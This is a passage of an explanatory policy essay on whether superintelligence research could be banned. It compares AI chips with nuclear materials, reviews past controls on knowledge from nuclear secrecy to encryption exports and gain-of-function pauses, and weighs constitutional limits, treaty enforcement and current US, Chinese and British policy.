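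Chips can also be repurposed much faster than uranium. Highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel needs some processing before it can go in a bomb, which gives inspectors time to notice that it is missing. A data centre that serves a chatbot today could start training a model tomorrow if its chips have fast enough connections, so monthly checks might be too infrequent.

AI chips also improve with each generation, whereas plutonium-239 made today is no better than plutonium-239 made in 1945. Treaty drafters can allow for this by counting H100-equivalents instead of chips, but someone then has to keep rating new chips. The rating depends on the task, because a chip may be excellent at inference and mediocre at training.

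The most important difference is that the amount needed for a dangerous result keeps changing. Suppose again that a superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. About 63,000 H100s running at half speed for a year could do that, so 63,000 could serve as the significant quantity of chips. The table shows how that number would shrink if methods improved by a factor of three or six a year.

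| Years from now | H100s needed at 3× a year | H100s needed at 6× a year | IAEA figure for plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63,000 | 63,000 | 8 kg |
| 1 | 21,000 | 11,000 | 8 kg |
| 3 | 2,300 | 290 | 8 kg |
| 5 | 260 | 8 | 8 kg |

If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell by a factor of three each year, inspectors who now look for 8 kg would have to look for about 33 grams after five years. They would have to watch far more places, and measurement errors that are tolerable now could hide enough plutonium for a bomb.

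The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends partly on knowledge, since a skilled designer can use less than a beginner. This is one reason people dispute the IAEA's figures. But physics limits how far the amount can fall. The critics want a one-time reduction in the figure by a factor of about eight. If AI methods improved by a factor of three a year, they would improve that much in less than two years, and nobody knows where the improvement would stop.

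The IAEA can keep using the same threshold for plutonium without controlling what physicists study. Inspectors counting chips would have to keep lowering their threshold unless research on better training methods also slowed down.

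## How have past controls on knowledge worked?

Weapons treaties mostly leave research alone, but governments and scientists have restricted knowledge in other ways since the 1930s. Some of these controls have lasted for decades, and others collapsed within months. They also limit different things:

| The rule limits | People it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Researchers who depend on the funder | Work that somebody else pays for |
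| Experiments | Anyone under the law who does the work | Theory, and experiments abroad |
| Publication | Anyone who wants to share a result | The research itself, and other people who find the same result |
| Access to a finished product | Customers, especially foreign ones | The developer, who can keep improving the product |

### Nuclear secrets

Physicists began restricting knowledge about nuclear fission before governments did. In 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to stop publishing work on chain reactions. A group in Paris published anyway. In 1940, American scientists set up a voluntary committee that asked journals to hold back sensitive papers, and most of the important results stopped appearing. But in 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the leading researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded that they were working on a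 bomb, and he wrote to Stalin.

After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy a law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls "Restricted Data", which means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material for energy, unless the government has declassified it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes such information as "born secret" because the law treats it as classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. A physicist with no government job could therefore break the law by sharing a bomb design they had worked out on their own.

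The government has enforced this mainly against its own employees and contractors, who did almost all the weapons work. The best-known attempt to enforce it against outsiders came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article called "The H-Bomb Secret". Its author, Howard Morland, said his information was already public. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts. As far as he knew, no American court had stopped a publication in this way before.

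Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, because that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. To show how much one idea can matter, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s overlooked a basic feature of chain reactions, and nobody noticed for about a year.

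He also reasoned that if he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe free speech, but a later court could correct him. Wrongly allowing it, he thought, might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. Supporters of AI research restrictions make much the same argument, that nobody can take back a published method.

The injunction lasted about six months. In a later ruling in the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin described the magazine's argument that "the secret is out" because the three key concepts were already public. Warren kept the injunction in place, but in September other newspapers published the same information and the government gave up. Morland's article appeared in the November issue, according to EBSCO. No higher court decided whether the government can apply "born secret"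 to private citizens.

The law is still in force, but secrecy alone would not have stopped other countries from getting the bomb. Spies helped the Soviet Union test one in 1949. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Building it would have required plutonium, which was much harder to get than the knowledge. Secrecy probably delayed weapons programmes, while controlling materials did more to prevent them.

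### Secrecy orders on patents

The United States can also order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. During the Second World War, the government imposed thousands of these secrecy orders and lifted most of them in 1945. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the system permanent. If an interested government agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor not to disclose the invention.

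The US Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. One allows fairly wide use of the invention but prevents illegal exports, another treats it like any other classified material, and a general order covers everything else. An order lasts a year, and agencies can keep renewing it. An inventor can ask for permission to disclose the invention or for the order to end, but the defence agency concerned decides. The office expects to receive only about five requests a year to cancel an order.

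The number of secrecy orders is growing. According to Patent Office figures in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 were in effect at the end of September 2024. Over the previous twelve months, agencies had cancelled 40 orders and imposed 356 new ones, up from 45 in 2020. Still, fewer than one patent application in a thousand leads to an order, given the roughly 475,000 new applications that USPTO (2026) counted in the following year.

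The system has lasted partly because most of the inventors involved already work with the government. The Federation of American Scientists (2016), a research group that studies government secrecy, found that most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government involvement. Aftergood's figures show only 76 new orders on private inventors from 2020 to 2024, a kind of order the Federation considers constitutionally suspect. The Federation also notes that the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what it suppresses.

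Orders on academics have gone less smoothly. In 1978, the government imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device. After he and his university protested publicly, the government cancelled the order within about two months.

For AI, the main weakness of patent secrecy orders is that they apply only to people who seek patents. A company can use a new training method and keep it as a trade secret, and an academic can publish one without applying for a patent. The orders also do not forbid research, so an inventor who is barred from telling people about an invention can usually go on improving it.

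### Encryption and the export laws

Governments once did almost all serious research on encryption. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish powerful methods, and by the 1990s online businesses needed them to protect payments. American intelligence agencies worried that foreign targets would use the same methods to hide their messages. The US government therefore treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it.

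Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials replied that he would need one to export his academic paper, his computer code or his instructions in English. After several fruitless exchanges of letters, he sued.

Later rules exempted printed code but covered the same code on a floppy disk or the internet, where foreigners could download it. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, exploited this gap by printing its code as books, shipping them to Europe and scanning them there.

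A district court ruled for Bernstein, and the government appealed. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999), writing for two of the three judges on an appeals panel, held that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. Less than five months later, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case.

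The rehearing never happened, because the government greatly relaxed the rules in January 2000. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls the district court's 1997 decision the leading case on free speech and encryption. Fletcher's opinion is more famous but not binding precedent.

The controls ended partly because of lawsuits, but also because foreign companies were selling strong encryption, American companies were losing customers, and millions of people needed secure websites. The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption, since many companies sold deliberately weakened versions abroad. But those versions also made ordinary users less safe, because some web software kept supporting them for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit this support.

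AI research today resembles encryption in the 1990s more than nuclear physics in the 1940s. The work has enormous commercial value, universities teach it, and people can send the results abroad in seconds. The important difference is that encryption programs ran on home computers, while the most powerful AI models still need expensive chips.

### Hacking tools and the people who fix the holes

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate controls on exports with military uses. In 2013, its 41 members added surveillance tools to their control list after reports that Western companies had helped repressive governments spy on dissidents. The new controls covered the systems used to operate or deliver "intrusion software", as well as the technology for developing it. The term roughly means software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run outside commands.

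Good and bad hackers use much of the same technology. To get a flaw fixed, a researcher often has to show the software's maker how to exploit it. The notice in the Federal Register (2015) proposed American rules to implement the controls, with no exception for security research. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that researchers could have needed a licence every time they sent such a demonstration abroad or showed it to a foreigner in the United States. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal after many objections.

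The mistake took years to fix because members can change the list only by consensus. The United States added technical experts to its negotiating team but failed to get narrower wording in December 2016. It succeeded a year later, and the revised controls exempt technology shared to report flaws or respond to cyberattacks. Other members had already put the original version into their national laws, as a participant in the talks wrote in The Hill, so their researchers worked under the broad wording until then.

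The United States adopted a narrower rule in 2021. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, the rule does not cover intrusion software itself and keeps both exemptions, but it is so complex that the government had to publish extensive answers to questions about it.

Hinck notes that European companies kept selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators after the controls took effect. The original controls alarmed researchers who fix security holes but did not reliably stop the sales they were meant to stop. The exemptions took four years to negotiate, even though most of the countries involved wanted to protect legitimate research. An AI research ban could likewise alarm interpretability researchers without reliably stopping developers, because both groups may study the same methods.

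### Biologists impose a pause on themselves

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They worried, for example, that somebody might put genes from a cancer-causing virus into bacteria that live in people. The pause had no legal force, but there are no known violations.

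The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, and scientists would postpone the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. It relaxed them over the next few years as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe.

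The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments was unusually easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew each other, and most of them depended on public grants. Paul Berg and his colleagues had also named the types of experiment they meant, so people could tell whether they were complying. Everyone expected the pause to be short. A ban on AI research that might last for decades would be much harder to keep.

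The later rules on recombinant DNA had some force because they were conditions of NIH grants. In 1980, Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without the required approval. The NIH took away some of his funding, and he lost his position as a department head. Grant conditions would have been less of a deterrent to a scientist who didn't need NIH funding.

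### Flu papers and funding pauses

Warren mentioned the Federation of American Scientists' warning in the Progressive case that recombinant DNA might one day produce knowledge too dangerous to publish. This happened in 2011, after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

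In December 2011, a board that advises the US government asked the journals to publish the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals held the papers back while officials looked, without success, for a workable way to give those details to researchers who needed them. In March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full within a few months.

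The Dutch government also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and got one. A Dutch court later agreed that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that decision aside in 2015 without ruling on whether he needed one. European export laws can therefore affect publication too, though the dispute delayed the paper by only weeks.

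Limits on the experiments lasted longer than limits on the papers. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they extended to about a year. In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The funding pause covered work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious. The NIH director later said the pause had halted 21 projects and that ten of them had received exceptions.

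In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews. The pause had not applied to privately funded or foreign laboratories, though the White House asked them to stop voluntarily. In 2016, the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan. Critics have disputed that decision since the COVID-19 pandemic.

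On 5 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order with wider restrictions. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal funding for life-science research for up to five years. The order also called for a plan to deal with research that the government does not fund, which a funding rule cannot restrict.

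When the NIH restricted dangerous research, stopping payments was quicker than deciding which projects were dangerous. The agency told scientists to check their own projects and then suspended dozens of them. Many researchers complained that they could not tell what counted as dangerous. A new policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one.

### A prison sentence for gene editing

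He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited starting a pregnancy with genetically altered embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen therefore convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

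He Jiankui left prison in 2022. By then, China had made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, and no other scientist is publicly known to have produced an edited baby since his conviction. That fits Scher's guess that making AI research a crime would deter most people from doing it. But most scientists have little to gain from gene-editing a baby except notoriety, while a better AI method could be worth billions.

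The case is less encouraging about detection. Several scientists in the United States knew about the project and did not report it publicly. It became public after the twins were born, when a journalist found documents in a clinical trial registry. An isolated AI researcher could be harder to detect, because they would not need patients, a hospital or a registry entry.

### A control on finished AI models

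In June 2026, the US government used its export laws to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model from Anthropic. Before then, anyone could use Fable, which had safeguards against misuse. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards and was available to fewer customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export powers against a particular frontier model.

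On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. That evening, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

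Lutnick did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It argued the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process based on technical facts. Officials did not publish their evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

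The controls lasted 18 days. The government first let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future releases and report malicious activity (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic also introduced new filters for harmful cybersecurity requests. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* says these filters would temporarily divert some routine programming work to an older model.

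This order was one of the fastest controls on any technology, because customers used the models through Anthropic's own computers and the company could turn off access. It would have achieved very little if Anthropic had already published the models' weights.

The order did not forbid Anthropic from training a better model or inventing a better method. It could still have slowed research, because the company's researchers rely heavily on AI and its foreign employees could not legally use the two models. If the controls had lasted for months, the access restriction might have become a partial research restriction.

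### Does the US Constitution protect AI research?

The First Amendment protects scientific publication as speech. A treaty would not remove this protection, because the Supreme Court said in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no treaty can override the Constitution. A law's constitutionality therefore depends on whether it limits what researchers say or what they do.

A rule that makes researchers get approval before publishing is a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. According to Fletcher, a licensing system needs three safeguards to overcome that presumption: officials must decide within a short, fixed time, courts must be able to review the decision quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case.

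The encryption rules failed on all three. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but they could refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants who lost could not appeal to a court. Lawmakers could design a better system for AI papers, but it would still need clear criteria, since Fletcher also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion. The test in the MIRI draft treaty, whether research would "materially advance" superintelligence, might be too vague.

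Fletcher's panel also had to decide whether computer code is speech. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because code can control a machine directly. Fletcher replied that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. A federal appeals court in Ohio agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech.

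Courts can still restrict the publication of some programs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A new optimiser would probably count as speech under either decision, though a court might allow some limits on releasing a working version. The case for treating model weights as speech is weaker, because nobody can read billions of numbers and understand the idea they express.

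Supporters of a publication ban could cite Warren's ruling, but it is a weak precedent from a single district judge. He also relied on a law that specifically covered nuclear weapons data, and Congress has passed no such law for AI. Everyone agreed that hydrogen bombs existed and could kill millions, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so a judge may be less willing to stop a researcher from publishing a method that could contribute to one. The best reply is that Warren blocked Morland's article even though it only made a bomb somewhat easier to develop.

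A ban on experiments would probably fare better. A chemist has no constitutional right to make nerve gas, even if she would learn something from it. Fletcher discusses an example from an earlier Supreme Court case, in which a newspaper needs a city building permit for a new printing plant, like anybody else. Requiring the permit does not normally violate free speech, because the law has nothing to do with what the newspaper prints. A compute cap is similar because it applies to every large training run, whatever the developer believes or hopes to publish.

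A ban on testing better training methods is harder to defend, because it singles out experiments by what people might learn from them. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects experiments. Researchers could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Court said that creating and spreading information are both speech. They could also point out that a machine learning experiment consists largely of writing code. The government would answer that it forbids only running the code, which is conduct. The government's argument seems stronger, especially if scientists remain free to discuss the methods.

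The MIRI draft also bans teaching prohibited research and funding it. The closest Supreme Court case is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful activities. A court might therefore allow a ban on advising a known illegal AI project, but it would be much less likely to allow a ban on an open university lecture about efficient training.

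The government has the most freedom when it decides what to fund. It can refuse to pay for research into more capable AI without banning anyone from doing it. But the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government cannot use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded project.

### Which conditions does AI meet?

These cases are too few to establish a rule, and historians mostly study the secrets that came out. But the controls that worked tended to have several advantages, and controls on AI would have only some of them.

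| Condition | Evidence from past controls | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few experts | Helped in 1974; by the 1990s, too many people understood encryption | Partly: perhaps tens of thousands matter, but millions know the basics |
| State funding | Helped with nuclear weapons and virus research | Mostly absent: companies pay for frontier work |
| Shared fear | Helped biologists agree to pauses | Divided |
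| Costly equipment or materials | Helped with nuclear weapons; absent for encryption | Present for large training runs, absent for many experiments |
| Little commercial demand | Helped with military patents; absent for encryption | Absent |
| A clear boundary | Helped in 1974; absent for hacking tools and much virus research | Present for compute limits, mostly absent for research |

Money may be the biggest difference. A funding pause can stop work at a virus laboratory within days, but it would do little to stop a company that funds its own research. Governments would have to use criminal law, licences or control of chips instead. They would also have to stop people from earning very large profits, which nobody had to do at Asilomar.

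Fear could partly make up for this. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey at top AI conferences in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. But most respondents thought the risk was lower. Berg's pause worked because almost everyone who could do the experiments agreed to stop. If a third of the laboratories had carried on, the others would probably not have waited long.

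The staff of the leading AI companies meet more of the conditions than other researchers. There are only a few thousand of them, they need expensive chips to test ideas at scale, and many already keep methods secret for commercial reasons. A government could build on that secrecy, much as it has with defence contractors. Academics with a few chips are closer to Bernstein. Their careers depend on publishing, they can put a result online in minutes, and in the United States they can sue the government.

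## Would governments adopt such limits, and at what cost?

Even a law that survives in court has no effect until a government enforces it. Enforcement could range from withdrawing an academic's grant to launching an airstrike on a data centre, so a government considering limits on AI also has to consider how far it would go to enforce them.

### What happens after someone finds a violation?

Most violators would face their own government first. Article IX of the MIRI draft treaty requires each member state to punish restricted research severely enough to deter it, but leaves the sentences to national law. Scher and colleagues point to the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also suggest that states could consider treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity. (The British and American bills contain their own penalties.)

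Governments could start more gently by cutting off funding, though this would mostly affect academics. They could also pay people to stop. In 1994, the International Science and Technology Center began giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would have less reason to sell their skills abroad. A similar programme for AI would cost much more per person, since leading AI researchers earn far more than Soviet physicists did.

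Article XI gives a government suspected of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. If the United States or China accused the other, the accused state would help judge the case, as it would with challenge inspections.

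As a last resort, the treaty would let any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build ASI take Protective Actions, which include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing its chips, and destroying its hardware by military force. The member would not have to ask the Council beforehand, though the Council would review the actions afterwards. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use these actions to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

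A state that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, and it would still be a possible target afterwards.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq and Iran were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, or China an American one, it could start a nuclear war, and a promise in a treaty might not prevent retaliation. The threat of force is therefore much more credible against small states than against the two countries most likely to build ASI.

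States could also respond to cheating by cheating themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses treaties that states would verify through security features in AI chips. Under one version, if a state broke the rules, the others would probably stop verifying and complying too. This threat is easier to believe than the threat of an airstrike because states would lose less by carrying it out, but doing so would end the ban.

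### Which violations would states act on?

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that a suspected violation is real. Acting on it would cost C, including the risk of war, and would prevent harm H if the suspicion is correct. The government has a reason to act if pH is greater than C, or

p > C/H.

Research violations are less likely than development violations to satisfy this inequality. The evidence is usually weaker, so p is lower. Destroying a laboratory also doesn't destroy what its scientists have learned, so acting prevents less harm and C/H is higher.

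| | Undeclared data centre | Suspected research programme |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that an accuser can show | Satellite images, power lines, chip purchases | Testimony, intercepted messages, staff movements |
| Likely denial | "It does ordinary computing" | "It is safety research" or "There is no programme" |
| Whom the state can blame | A company, though officials would find it hard to claim they had missed a large site | A company, or one disobedient researcher |
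| Remedy that others can confirm | Turning off, removing or destroying the chips | None that removes the knowledge |

The likely denial matters less when the accusation concerns a data centre. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents breaks the treaty whatever it is used for, so the accuser only has to show that it exists. Proving a research violation requires showing what people were working on, and perhaps also that the work would "materially advance" superintelligence.

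Deniability makes a weak response more likely, because allies who doubt the evidence may refuse to join sanctions. But it could also make an excessive response more likely. A leader who thinks ASI would kill everyone will set H so high that even a 1% suspicion seems worth acting on. If leaders acted on suspicions of 1% and those estimates were right, 99 of every 100 confrontations would be over programmes that did not exist. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of suspected weapons stockpiles that inspectors never found.

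Milder responses suit uncertain evidence better. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks at one site, a temporary shutdown of its chips or a partial penalty. Most of these measures work better on data centres, since inspectors can confirm that chips are off but not that people have stopped thinking about a problem. For a suspected research programme, cutting off its chips might therefore be the most useful penalty.

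Difficulty in assigning blame can weaken the response to violations of either research or development limits. Baker and colleagues ask how inspectors would decide whether to blame a cloud provider or its customer, and whether a government had backed a company's violation. They suggest requiring providers and host governments to report violations, since they should usually notice them before foreign inspectors do. A government that failed to report an enormous data centre would look complicit, but it might not have known about a group of five researchers.

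### What would each government gain or lose?

The United States would give up the most because it is ahead. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would end that lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So an American president has little reason to stop alone and good reason to insist that any agreement cover everyone.

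China would benefit from an American halt but suspects the motives behind one. When American officials met their Chinese counterparts in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, the Chinese officials dismissed the fear of runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

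Research limits would probably increase that suspicion, because the MIRI draft's restrictions on chip research could stop China from catching up in that field. A compute cap would look fairer, because it would make the American advantage in chips less valuable.

Whether a government would cheat depends mainly on what its leaders expect superintelligence to do. If they expect to lose control of it, they gain nothing by building it secretly, and a treaty mainly has to reassure them that nobody else is building it. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory for this reason. If leaders expect to control a superintelligence, they may believe that winning the race could bring them enormous military and economic power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on a secret project and billions more on deceiving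 inspectors. It recommends making violations vastly more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the current balance between the United States and China is bad for cooperation because the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

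Other countries would have much less say. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined American-Chinese coalition could attract nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or pressure them with sanctions. But only the Executive Council could amend the treaty, and its amendments would apply without other members' consent. A country such as France, which has its own AI companies, might be reluctant to sign a treaty that two rivals could rewrite. A country that stayed out could try to attract banned developers, but it would still need chips. Baker and colleagues recommend export controls to keep chips in cooperative countries.

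### Where does official policy stand?

In public, at least, the American, Chinese and British governments were not close to banning superintelligence in early December 2026. President Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the White House said that he and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A policy on "super intelligence" may therefore have nothing to do with ASI.

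Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the time, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). But Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

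On 3 December, American officials and the companies agreed on some deadlines. The companies promised to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models by the end of the year. They also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments limits the size of a training run or forbids any research, though auditors with good access could later help to check such limits.

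The talks between the United States and China are also about managing AI rather than stopping it. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents. Reporting rules are a much smaller step than allowing foreign inspectors into a data centre, but a treaty would need them too.

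In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the US-China AI dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Shortly before meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent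 says*, 2026). Neither government announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China threatened countermeasures. Both governments already control chips, but they do so to compete with each other.

The British government has also avoided committing itself to an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026 whether it would propose one. Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied, said that existing regulators should deal with most AI where people use it, and she would not speculate about new laws, according to Hansard (2026), the official record. The government later refused to support the private member's bill.

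The peers disagreed mainly about whether a moratorium could work. Lord Tarassenko said he had concluded, after talking with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, that one would be unenforceable. Lord Patel preferred regulation in cooperation with other countries. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term with Trump as president. She wanted to require researchers to tell the government what they were working on, which is close to the "controlled research" category in the MIRI draft.

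Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first. He argued that a superintelligence takes fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and is easier to hide. That is probably wrong as long as frontier training needs thousands of chips, but better methods could make it true.

Official attitudes can change quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Trump administration had shown little interest in talking to China about AI until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. Within weeks, officials were discussing an emergency channel. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures, so that governments could act at such moments without agreeing to everything at once. So far, the alarm has led to talks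 and voluntary promises but no limits.

### Is superintelligence too speculative to ban?

An article in the online magazine Persuasion argues that a ban on superintelligence would have immediate costs, while the danger it is meant to prevent may never arise. The article is a reply to Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, who had called for a treaty to impose such a ban. Its author argues that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, so it makes little sense to say that a machine has more of it than a person. He also thinks that self-improvement will reach a limit, as nearly every real process does, and that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. For example, a system that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it.

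The first argument is a good reason to keep the word "intelligence" out of a law, but legislators can use another criterion. The UK bill's definition, for example, depends on the harm a system can do. The second argument shows that there is a limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is near human ability.

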